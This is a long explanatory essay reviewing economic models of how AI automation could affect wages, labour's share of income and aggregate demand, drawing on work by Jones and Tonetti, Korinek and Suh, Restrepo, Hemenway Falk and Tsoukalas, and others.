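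They test the model by linking O*NET's tasks to ratings of AI exposure and to Anthropic's data on what people use AI for. The steps that AI carries out do cluster in runs. Among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, those whose exposed steps are more spread out use AI for fewer of them. AI is also more likely to do a given kind of step in occupations where it does the neighbouring steps. However, a GPT model supplied the order of steps in each occupation, so the tests depend on how accurately it ordered them. The tests also cover only which steps AI does, not wages.

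### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, extend the idea from one job to a whole economy. They use the task model with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, which means one task cannot easily replace another. Total output therefore stays finite even with unlimited amounts of some tasks, because the other tasks, the *weak links*, are still scarce.

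Suppose a group of tasks that accounts for a share s of national income becomes free and unlimited, while the amount of everything else stays the same. If σ is the elasticity of substitution, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs (σ) is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. If σ is 0.3, the gain would be under 1%. The gains are small because other inputs remain limited, just as a hospital with perfect scheduling software still has the same number of nurses and beds. These estimates leave out what the people who used to write the software could produce in other work, which might add about as much again.

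Jones and Tonetti then assume that AI takes over the work that earns half of all wages, roughly everything someone could do remotely at a computer, and does it with unlimited productivity. This work accounts for a third of GDP, but output rises by only 18%. The result is very sensitive to the elasticity, σ. Output rises by 50% if σ is 0.5, more than triples if it is 0.75, and becomes infinite if it is 1.

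So the estimate of σ matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti cite studies that put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model this elasticity is an upper limit on σ. They also note that a computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The price of computing fell by more than the quantity grew. If AI follows the same pattern, income should shift away from whatever AI makes plentiful and towards the work that remains scarce.

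For workers, everything then depends on whether some tasks go on needing people. Jones and Tonetti simulate three cases.

| Tasks that need people | Workers' share of income in the long run | Economic growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of tasks always need them | Rises towards 100% | Slows to about 0.5% a year |
| Dwindle towards none but never run out | Stays near 63% | Speeds up |
| Run out | Falls to zero | Explodes |

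In the first row, machines do 97% of tasks in unlimited amounts, so capital is no longer scarce and earns almost nothing, while every extra unit of output needs more human work. Workers end up with nearly all the income of a much richer country, although growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest these might include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building.

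They simulate the three cases at two speeds. If automation continues at the pace of the US private sector since 1950, the three cases are indistinguishable for about 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. At this faster speed, income becomes infinite before 2060 and workers' share of it falls to zero by then, unless some essential tasks still need people.

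Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that even this model contains little that is specific to AI. Its single stock of ideas improves machines at every task by a fixed rule, whereas in practice companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are greatest. The model cannot represent AI research that speeds up AI research in particular. It also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment and relieve the shortage of human labour that holds growth back. Coey doubts that figures fitted to the past 40 years or more will still hold after the AI progress of the last three to five years.

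The faster simulation answers part of this objection. But the historical pace it starts from is uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti asked an OpenAI research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. Across the private sector, they find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half what the tool reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. Coey's criticism is stronger on timing than on principle, because better-aimed research would remove weak links sooner, but any that remained would still be highly paid.

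According to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income falls to zero only if the set of tasks that need people shrinks faster than better tools and growth in the rest of the economy raise what those tasks earn. Total pay could therefore hold steady or rise for quite some time even as fewer tasks need people.

### Whether the easy or the hard tasks go

A worker can keep essential tasks and still take a pay cut if almost anyone could do the tasks she has left. Autor and Thompson use two assumptions to explain why bookkeepers became fewer and better paid while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid. The first is that expertise is hierarchical, so someone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, but not the reverse. The second is that tasks are bundled, so everyone in an occupation has to be able to do all of its remaining tasks.

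The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation. Software lowers the entry requirement when it automates the hard tasks, but leaves it high when it automates the easy ones, as it did for the bookkeepers. By changing who qualifies, automation shifts the supply of workers, whereas the displacement effect in the task model shifts the demand for them.

AI could either raise or lower the skill needed to work on a support desk. If it answers the simple questions, it becomes harder for beginners to get in. But if it works out what has gone wrong and what the company owes, and the agent only has to pass this on kindly, the firm can hire almost anyone with a pleasant manner. The role of a task can also differ between occupations. Proofreading, for example, is a chore for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant.

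To test the model, Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, used the words in each task's official description to measure how much expertise it requires, on the principle that specialised work needs rarer words. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each of 303 US occupations had lost or gained. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's required expertise was associated with an 18% rise in wages and a fall in employment. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks employed more people and paid more, while those that lost tasks employed fewer people without a fall in pay.

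These are patterns across occupations over four decades, and other explanations are possible. Autor and Thompson concede that bookkeeping may have shrunk because customers had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Their model excludes this by assuming that demand for each occupation's output has an elasticity above 1. Part of the rise in average pay may also have come from the least expert workers leaving, which raises the average even if nobody gets a raise.

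Firms can also divide one job's tasks among different workers. Gans imagines a hospital where AI begins to read the images. The hospital might have its radiologists both oversee the AI and advise other doctors, or it might split this work between a senior clinician and a technical specialist. If it splits the work, a skill that mattered little in the old job could command a salary of its own, while the skill that used to justify the radiologist's pay might be worth little.

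The older record is also a weaker guide to AI than it seems. Autor and Thompson stress that AI, unlike earlier software, can learn from examples, as people do. It may therefore take over expert tasks in occupations where computers took over only routine ones, such as filing. They expect new kinds of expertise to appear, as web design did, but the people who gain from new expertise are usually not the ones who lost out, and few laid-off factory workers, for example, became programmers.

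### Work that people want from other people

Some work may stay human because the person is part of what the customer is buying. An audience may want a human violinist, for example, however well a robot plays. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this kind of work the *relational sector*. He expects it to draw in workers as machines take over ordinary production, just as factories and offices drew in the 40% of Americans who once worked on farms. Customers' preference for people would also explain why some of Jones and Tonetti's weak links might never go away.

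*AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay from the US think tank EIG, gives examples from existing markets. Craft fairs stay popular although similar goods cost less on Amazon. In 2008 the owner of a $2 million Picasso was unhappy to learn that it was a forgery, although it looked exactly like the real thing.

In experiments described by Fortune (2026), Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical good once they learned that a random group would be unable to buy it. Imas and Graelin Mandel found that this premium shrank sharply if AI had helped make the product, because people saw it as easy to reproduce. Fortune also cites an estimate that over 75% of past shifts of work between sectors came from rising incomes rather than changing prices. If so, a country that AI makes richer could spend a growing share of its income on human services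 even as they become more expensive relative to everything else.

The experiments are narrower than the theory they support. The first is about exclusivity, but machine-made goods can also be exclusive, such as a limited run of trainers. The second suggests that AI makes scarce goods less appealing, but it does not show that buyers would pay more for a human nurse, driver or support agent, and many people who call a support desk only want their refund.

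It is easier to work out how large the sector would have to be. Suppose national income is 100, of which workers earn 60, and AI doubles it to 200 while taking over all ordinary production. If households spend 30% of the new total on services from people, and all of that money goes to the people who provide them, workers still earn 60. If households spend 15%, workers earn 30, half as much as before.

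The value of human work also depends on who does the spending. If most of the new income goes to a small number of owners, demand for human company, craft and performance would depend on their tastes, and many former office workers would be competing to supply it. Wages in the relational sector could then be low even as the best Broadway seats become more expensive.

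## What happens to wages if AI can do all work

In every argument so far for rising wages, people still have some work that machines cannot do or that customers want from a person. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what happens to pay as that work shrinks and perhaps runs out. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task people can do.

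### Tasks ranked by complexity

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, meaning the amount of computation each one takes. Machines can do every task up to some level of complexity, and that level rises as computers improve. People can do all the tasks, and on any task within its reach one machine does as much as one worker. In most of their simulations tasks are hard to swap for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Let G be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers, and suppose a worker with no machines produces 1. Output is then

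Y = 1 ÷ (G²/K + (1 − G)²/L).

The wage is again the output that one more worker adds. The table shows this wage for economies with 10 and 100 machines per worker.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Wage with 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Wages can collapse before AI can do everything. They rise at first because the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect. Later, workers crowd into the few remaining tasks, and each worker adds less. With 10 machines per worker, the wage peaks when machines can do about 70% of tasks and falls back to its starting level of 1 when they can do 91%. After that, so little human-only work remains that some people do the same tasks as machines, and a worker earns exactly what a machine costs to rent.

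With 100 machines per worker, the wage peaks much higher and later, but it still ends at 1. Extra machines raise pay only while some work needs people. Under full automation, this economy produces 101 per worker, and each worker receives 1.

### The race between automation and investment

The number of machines also changes, because people save and firms build more of them. Suppose that tasks get more complex without limit, so there is always harder work left for people. Wages can then rise for ever, but only if, as Korinek and Suh put it, automation proceeds slowly enough. With the values in their simulations, their formulas give these long-run results:

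| Remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run growth in wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation is better for workers up to a rate of 9% a year because it puts plentiful machines to use. Above that rate, firms cannot build machines fast enough to keep up. The percentages depend on illustrative values, including a very high return on machines, so they are less credible than the overall pattern.

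The result is different if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. Korinek and Suh simulate AI reaching that limit after 20 years and after 5 years, periods they take from predictions by Geoffrey Hinton. In the 20-year case, wages rise slightly, then collapse before AI reaches the limit. In the 5-year case, they collapse after about three years. With the simulations' starting values, wages fall to about 36% of their original level and stay there while the economy grows by 18% a year.

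They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of tasks unautomated, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse in this case too, but by about the ninth year firms have built enough machines to make labour scarce again, and wages start to grow. Nobody has measured how complex the hardest human tasks are, so the simulations cannot show which case applies, but they do imply that several years of rising wages would be poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

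A shortage of chips could cause a similar dip in wages. If AI suddenly becomes able to do many more tasks, people keep doing them until firms have enough chips. Wages fall as firms add chips, until people no longer do any of those tasks. Further investment then raises wages again. Korinek and Suh suggest the rapid rise of language models may be an example.

These results assume that all workers are identical. When Korinek and Suh let people differ in the hardest task they can do, AI overtakes the least skilled first. Those workers earn only what a machine costs to rent, while people who can still do tasks that machines can't may earn more. In the long run, pay could rise without limit for a shrinking group and collapse for almost everyone else.

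### A wage set by the price of computing power

Korinek and Suh assume that one machine replaces one worker in any task machines can do. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) allows the computing power needed to replace a person to vary by type of work. He assumes that AI can eventually do all work, including physical work through robots, and that computing power grows without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and his examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. *Supplementary* work can stay at a fixed amount without holding back growth, and he suggests it might include crafts, hospitality and customer support. As compute grows, firms automate all the bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy. They may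 leave some supplementary work to people.

Once AI does all the bottleneck work, people and machines add to output instead of multiplying each other's contributions. In the O-ring model, a better machine can make the worker beside it more valuable. In Restrepo's long run, another data centre adds to output but leaves a worker's contribution as it was. If all work is bottleneck work, output is

Y = A × (machine compute + human compute),

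where human compute is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. Each worker earns A times the compute needed to replace her. An employer would not pay more, because the compute would be cheaper.

An example economy has 50 office workers and 50 repairers, and its output is the geometric average of the two kinds of work. It takes 1 unit of compute to replace an office worker and 4 to replace a repairer.

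| Machine compute | Output | Office worker's wage | Repairer's wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 312.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 24,750 | 6,250 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1% |

The average wage rises by a quarter, from 0.50 to 0.625, but office workers lose half their pay. They would earn 1 if they could retrain as repairers. After that, wages stay the same no matter how much compute the economy adds, so workers' share of income approaches zero.

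In this model, wages do not necessarily fall when AI needs less compute to do people's work. If replacing each kind of worker took half as much compute, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, and both wages would stay the same. Workers' share of income would still fall, because their labor would be equivalent to half as much compute. An occupation's wage falls when the compute needed to do its work falls faster than the compute needed for other work.

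Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI if markets are competitive, returns to scale are constant, and compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Some of the workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they have not moved there, they must be adding at least as much where they are. The result applies only to total wages, so individual workers can still lose, as with the office workers.

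Whether workers gain also depends on the starting point. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one in which no AI or computers do any work. In their published *Discussion* of his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that today's economy is already partly automated, and they consider a gain to workers from here "much less assured". In Korinek and Suh's model, with 10 machines per worker, full automation leaves the wage at 1, no lower than it was with no automation. But workers who had been earning 4.7 under partial automation would lose almost four-fifths of their pay.

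Wages approach these levels only in the long run, and Restrepo describes two paths they could take. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. Total wages rise throughout, although workers with particular skills go through periods when their pay falls. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, each breakthrough immediately displaces workers. Automating the last task a group of workers can do always cuts their pay, because they have no other task to move to.

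The recent market looks more like scarcity. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, reports tight supply and a rise of about 30% in the price of renting AI chips during the first months of 2026. But a few months of prices are weak evidence about later decades, and Restrepo expects that the real path could mix the two.

### How small the workers' share could become

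In Restrepo's long run, the workers' share of income can be no larger than

human compute ÷ (machine compute + human compute).

He measures human compute by the speed of the brain, which he estimates at 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second. At 10^16 each, eight billion people have a total of 8 × 10^25. Workers' share can therefore be at most 50% when machines reach the same total, and at most about 1% when they reach a hundred times that.

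Restrepo's estimate that the world's machines can do 10^21 operations a second is now too low. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 simple (8-bit) operations a second, so together these chips could do about 4 × 10^22. That is forty times Restrepo's figure but only 1/2,000 of 8 × 10^25, so the formula puts almost no limit on the workers' share today.

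Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, capacity would reach 8 × 10^25 around the end of 2033 and a hundred times that about five years later. The cost makes this doubtful. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and the large cloud companies raised their spending by about 70% in 2025. Seven more years of 70% growth would take the total to about $40 trillion a year, roughly a third of what the world now produces, so AI would have to make the world much richer along the way.

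The brain's speed is the weakest part of the calculation. The formula depends on how much computing power an AI system would use to do a person's job, which may have little to do with how fast neurons work. A pocket calculator can replace a person doing long division while using a tiny fraction of 10^16 operations a second. The top of Restrepo's range for human compute is also a thousand times the bottom, which shifts the 50% date by about seven years if compute grows 2.6-fold a year.

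Counting operations is also a poor measure of what the machines can do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that chips' actual performance can differ from their specifications. In the year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold. A count of agents might be more useful. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with the leading models, or billions with efficient open ones. This estimate doesn't show how many agents it takes to replace one worker.

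Cost will also affect how soon firms replace people. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Costs have fallen much faster in some other areas. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance in maths, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the cost of automating most jobs fell that fast, automation would come much sooner, but Epoch AI's benchmarks do not cover repairs, care or much else that people do for pay.

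### Does comparative advantage protect workers?

A common reply is that people will always have something to trade. A producer has a *comparative advantage* in whatever it gives up less to make than others do, even if someone else is better at making everything. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) uses the textbook example of an investor who types faster than his secretary but still hires the secretary, because his own time is worth more spent on deals.

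Smith applies this to a doctor. Suppose a unit of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour as an AI doctor or $2,000 as an AI engineer, and a human doctor produces $200. If compute is limited, it is best to use the AI for engineering and let the human see patients, which produces $2,200 an hour in total. The human doctor keeps her job even though the AI would be five times as productive in it.

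The doctor's pay depends on how scarce compute is. Suppose patients value five hours with her as much as one hour with an AI doctor, which uses one unit of compute. She can then charge at most a fifth of what the AI doctor costs. If compute costs $2,000 a unit, AI appointments are too expensive to compete with her. If companies can supply unlimited compute at $20 a unit, she can charge only $4 an hour, which won't cover her rent even though she still has a comparative advantage in medicine.

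Smith argues that abundance will not have this effect, because a richer society spends more, so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising and makes it wasteful to use AI for anything else. Restrepo's model, in which compute and output both grow without limit, partly supports him. The value of a unit of compute does not fall to zero, but it levels off instead of rising forever. Workers still earn a wage, but it stops growing with the economy. For human pay to keep rising, as Smith thinks possible, something would have to hold back the supply of compute or leave people some essential work.

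When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not guaranteed. He wrote that they depend on limits that apply to AI but not to people. Chip factories may be such a limit, since their cost has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little. But if companies can turn more energy directly into more compute, AI and people compete for the same energy, and AI's owners might bid up the price until households can't afford it. Smith compares this to working horses, which were still good at pulling things when the land and labour needed to keep them became more valuable in other uses.

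In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an Epoch AI newsletter, Barnett (2025) makes the objection more general. Comparative advantage means that both sides are better off specialising and trading than not trading, but it does not guarantee either side a minimum income. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the principle does not determine how many jobs there will be or who receives the gains. A person without land or tools may gain from trade and still go hungry.

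### Land, energy and the price of food

Smith's worry and Restrepo's theorem depend on inputs that nobody can make more of, such as land, minerals and sunlight. Korinek and Suh add one such input to their model, with a tenth of all income going to its owners. When they rerun their simulation of slow automation, in which wages had grown steadily, wages instead peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years a worker earns only what a machine costs to rent. Because the supply of the scarce input is fixed, each additional machine adds less to output, so people eventually stop investing in more machines while AI continues to take over tasks. This happens however slowly AI takes over the remaining tasks, as long as their share keeps shrinking towards zero.

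Barnett's version uses a standard formula in which output depends on labour, capital and land. If land receives 10% of income, and AI workers multiply the labour force by a thousand while capital also grows a thousandfold, output rises about 500-fold and the wage halves. Land rents also rise 500-fold, so an hour's pay buys only a thousandth as much land. Technology that doubled output everywhere would restore the wage but also double rents. A hungry worker would instead be helped by technology that produces food with less land and energy.

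Barnett notes that before the Industrial Revolution, population growth on scarce land kept wages near *subsistence*, the least a person needs to stay alive. Wages could not remain below that level, because people died and the shortage of labour pushed wages back up. If AI can do all work, machines can replace the workers who die, and the lowest possible wage becomes the cost of running a machine, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

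Workers in rich countries would be deprived well before wages fell to subsistence level. If a machine that does a support agent's work costs $1 an hour to run, she can earn at most $8 in an eight-hour day for the same work, which is above subsistence but too little to keep her out of deprivation in a rich country.

Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two-in-three chance by 2125. He expects rapid innovation to support wages for some time, perhaps for many years after AGI arrives. He argues that wages will eventually fall because innovation must run out, since productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that growth will stop some day, but it gives little reason to expect a slowdown within a century, so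 the odds for 2125 depend mostly on Barnett's judgement.

AI that does scientific research could raise wages instead. In another extension of their model, Korinek and Suh let AI automate research, and each advance makes people as well as machines more productive. Wages can then start rising again even after a collapse. They expect that in reality innovation will be fast but scarce inputs will eventually hold it back, and they leave a model that combines the two to later work. Restrepo thinks AI would also expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the damage to wages. He adds that even if it did not, the sum of wages and the income from land and other scarce inputs would still rise. But people who lose their wages would gain nothing from higher rents unless they own land.

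### What the outcome depends on

Whether wages can support people therefore depends on four conditions.

| Condition | Better for wages | Worse for wages |
|---|---|---|
| Work that needs people | Some essential work always does | AI can do all of it |
| Speed | Firms build machines as fast as AI takes over tasks | AI takes over tasks faster than firms can build machines |
| Compute | It stays scarce, so replacing a worker is expensive | It becomes cheap to use in the worker's own job |
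| Land and energy | Technology makes them go further | AI uses them up faster than technology saves them |

Wages depend most on the work that still needs people, as in Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links. If no essential work needs people, wages depend on the price of compute and on whether AI competes with households for land and energy.

Governments could influence some of these conditions. Smith wants laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. Korinek and Suh consider *nostalgic jobs*, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which a society might reserve for people even if machines could do them as well or better. Such jobs might not last. If AI judges became clearly fairer than human ones, for example, it might be hard to justify keeping human judges.

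Korinek and Suh also work out what a government would do if it cared only about wage growth. In the 20-year scenario, it would leave automation alone until about year 14 and then slow it down, and wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost everything that full automation could have produced.

A society that accepted full automation could have that output, but most people would need an income other than wages. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect investments and other income to leave most people much better off even if wages collapse. *Life after work*, where they make this prediction, was published by Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Whether people who own little ended up better off would depend on who owned the compute and how much of the income from it those owners shared.

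## Whether layoffs could shrink the spending that firms depend on

The wage models discussed so far assume that someone buys everything an economy can produce. But workers are also customers, and a support agent who loses her job stops eating out and puts off replacing her car. If enough people do the same, restaurants and car makers lose sales and cut staff too, including people whose work AI cannot do. AI could therefore reduce total spending in the economy, which economists call *aggregate demand*, even while making firms more productive.

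### The 2028 crisis scenario

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) made this argument famous in February 2026. It is a fictional investment memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. Citrini, a small investment research firm, wrote the memo, and Alap Shah, chief investment officer at Lotus Technology Management, contributed the idea. It opens with the warning that it is "a scenario, not a prediction". Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo had helped cause that week's dip in the stock market.

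The crisis comes from a loop with, in the memo's words, "no natural brake". Companies lay off office workers and spend some of the savings on better AI, which lets them lay off more. The laid-off workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and try to protect their profits by replacing more staff with AI. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and drivers' pay falls as many others like her do the same.

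The memo is weaker on where the money goes. In its example, a company cuts its wage bill from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million. The extra $15 million for AI goes to AI firms, chip makers and data centre builders, and the other $15 million saved is extra profit. Total spending falls only if the recipients of that $30 million spend or invest less of it than the laid-off staff would have spent.

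### Why each firm automates too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might lay off workers even if they could see such a crisis coming. It models a sector of N identical firms. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole cost saving, but the loss of that worker's spending is spread equally across the sector, so the firm bears only 1/N of it.

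In their illustration, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the sector's products, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income through new jobs or benefits. If the wage is w, replacing a worker saves the firm 0.7w. The worker loses 0.7w in income and would have spent half of that in the sector, so the sector loses 0.35w in sales. In a sector of 100 firms, the firm that replaced the worker loses only 0.0035w of those sales, and the other 99 lose the rest.

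Each further task is harder to hand over to AI. Suppose the cost of installing AI rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to a full wage for the hardest. Firms acting together would count all the lost sales and stop when the next task cost 0.35w to hand over, with 35% of tasks automated. A firm acting alone ignores most of the lost sales and carries on. The model's formulas give these results:

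| Firms in the sector | Tasks automated | Profit gained per original job | Workers' total income compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% of a wage | 76% |
| 2 | 53% | 4.6% of a wage | 63% |
| 7 | 65% | 1.6% of a wage | 55% |
| Very many | 70% | Nothing | 51% |

With very many firms, the sector automates twice as much as would be best for the firms as a group. Their profits end up no higher than if nobody had automated anything, while workers lose about half their income.

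Owners can also end up worse off than before. Suppose AI costs nothing to install and 80% of the wage, w, to run. Replacing a worker then saves a firm 0.2w but costs the sector 0.35w in sales. With only two firms, each bears 0.175w of that loss, which is less than the saving, so both replace all their workers. But each also bears half the loss from the other's layoffs, so both lose 0.15w per job. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by replacing its workers whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. A promise to hold back wouldn't help, because either firm would profit from breaking it.

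Owners lose out in this way only while AI is fairly expensive to run or install. If it cost nothing, replacing a worker would save a full wage, and the sector's sales could never fall by more than that wage. Replacing everyone would then be the most profitable choice for firms both individually and collectively. Workers' losses would also be largest in this case.

### Taxes, basic income and retraining

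Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies by whether they bring automation back to the level that is best for the firms jointly.

| Remedy | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Tax on capital income | None. It takes the same fraction of profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same |
| Universal basic income | None. It adds the same amount to spending however many workers firms replace |
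| Retraining | Narrows the gap, but closes it only if displaced workers regain all their lost income |
| Shares in the firm for workers | Narrows the gap, but no firm would offer them voluntarily |
| Agreements among firms | Fail, because each firm gains by breaking them |
| Tax on each automated task | Closes the gap |

The tax on automation equals the sales that other firms lose each time a firm automates a task. In the illustration with many firms, the tax is 0.35w per task. It cuts the saving from automating a task from 0.7w to 0.35w, so firms stop after automating 35% of tasks. Governments could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the lost spending and therefore the tax needed later. The tax authority would have to measure how much work each firm had automated, and a country that imposed the tax alone might drive the work abroad.

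Retraining makes automation less harmful but does not reduce how much firms automate. If retraining let workers recover 65% of their lost income instead of 30%, lost sales would halve and the level of automation that is best for the firms jointly would rise to about 53%, but firms in a crowded sector would still automate 70%.

The finding that basic income would not slow automation covers only an equal payment to everyone from general revenue, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against applying it to other designs. They also accept that such a payment would raise living standards, so it could still prevent deprivation. In an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), Shah proposed a tax on windfall gains from AI. In the model, this would work like a tax on capital income, paying for support without changing how many workers firms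 replace.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In the basic model, wages are fixed and owners spend none of their profits in the sector. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let wages fall as workers lose their jobs, firms save less by using AI and so automate less. Excess automation disappears only once the wages of those still employed have fallen so close to the cost of AI that replacing workers is no longer profitable.

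Spending by owners also reduces excess automation, though not by much when installing AI is costly. If owners spent half their profits in the sector, seven firms would automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%, still far above the 35% that would be best for them as a group.

Better AI makes the problem worse, because if AI produces more per task than a person, each firm also automates to take customers from its rivals. Since all of them do it, no firm's market share grows. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that measuring income in money, as the model does, understates the gain to consumers, because the extra output lowers prices and each dollar buys more.

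In the basic model, every firm makes the same quantity whether people or AI do the work, and the price falls until customers have bought all of it. Revenue falls but output does not, and anyone whose income has held up can buy more than before. The trap can therefore explain lost profits and wages, but not, by itself, a recession like the one in the Citrini scenario.

The model also covers only one sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect adding others to worsen the problem, since layoffs in one sector reduce sales in the rest. But firms' spending on AI would also become sales and wages in other sectors, and their model leaves that income out.

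### Lower prices and reinvested profits

Within days of the Citrini scenario's publication, the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) replied that higher productivity either lowers prices, so incomes buy more, or raises profits, which owners spend, invest or pay in tax. It also pointed out that when measured output rises, some part of demand must rise too, because national accounts record all output as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. This is a good objection to "Ghost GDP", Citrini's name for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. But it doesn't rule out a recession, because the accounts also balance when output falls.

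Lower prices mainly help people who still have an income. If prices fall by 10% but a former support agent's income halves, she can buy only 56% of what she used to, and her mortgage payment stays the same.

Lower prices could also save jobs where demand is elastic. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulates a market of 300 job seekers and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for the same jobs as people, at 70% of the wage. AI raises unemployment by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity of demand is 1.5, by 4.1 points when it is 2, and by only 0.3 points when it is 8, because firms then expand enough to employ both people and AI. The simulation holds wages fixed and leaves out any fall in firms' sales when displaced workers spend less. Fofanah chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the results are not estimates for real labour markets.

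Reinvested profits can replace workers' spending, but only while firms expect to sell what the new equipment makes. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks whether firms would keep investing if they expected weak demand. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model a whole economy in which they might not keep investing.

Suppose national income is 100. Workers earn 60 and spend all of it, and owners' consumption and firms' investment make up the other 40 of spending. AI then cuts workers' share of income from 60% to 57%. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, owners and firms still spend 40 in this model, because better machines encourage investment as much as lower expected sales discourage it. Since workers spend exactly what they earn, the owners' 43% share of income must equal the 40 that owners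 and firms spend. Total income therefore falls to 40 ÷ 0.43, or about 93. Workers earn 53, about 12% less than before, and owners still earn 40.

Citadel Securities argued that demand would fall lastingly only if AI replaced nearly all labour, adoption was rapid, computing power grew without limit, there was little new investment and the government did not respond. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a shift of three percentage points in the division of income is enough to cause a lasting fall if interest rates and fiscal policy do not respond.

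### When interest rates can help

The central bank can turn the slump into a boom by lowering interest rates, which encourages owners to consume and firms to invest. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, AI raises what the economy can produce at full employment by 10%, from 100 to 110. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, income eventually reaches 110 and workers earn about 63, more than before AI, though their consumption falls at first. Cheaper credit can raise spending whatever caused it to fall, so the Citrini scenario is too quick to dismiss rate cuts on the grounds that AI, not expensive credit, caused the layoffs.

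Rate cuts have limits in this model. In the early years, AI reduces the demand for labour before firms have built enough machines to raise output much, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so real wages fall only if prices rise, and the central bank has to choose between higher inflation and higher unemployment. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, described a similar dilemma in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2026) and suggested that education and workforce policy might deal with AI-related unemployment better than monetary policy.

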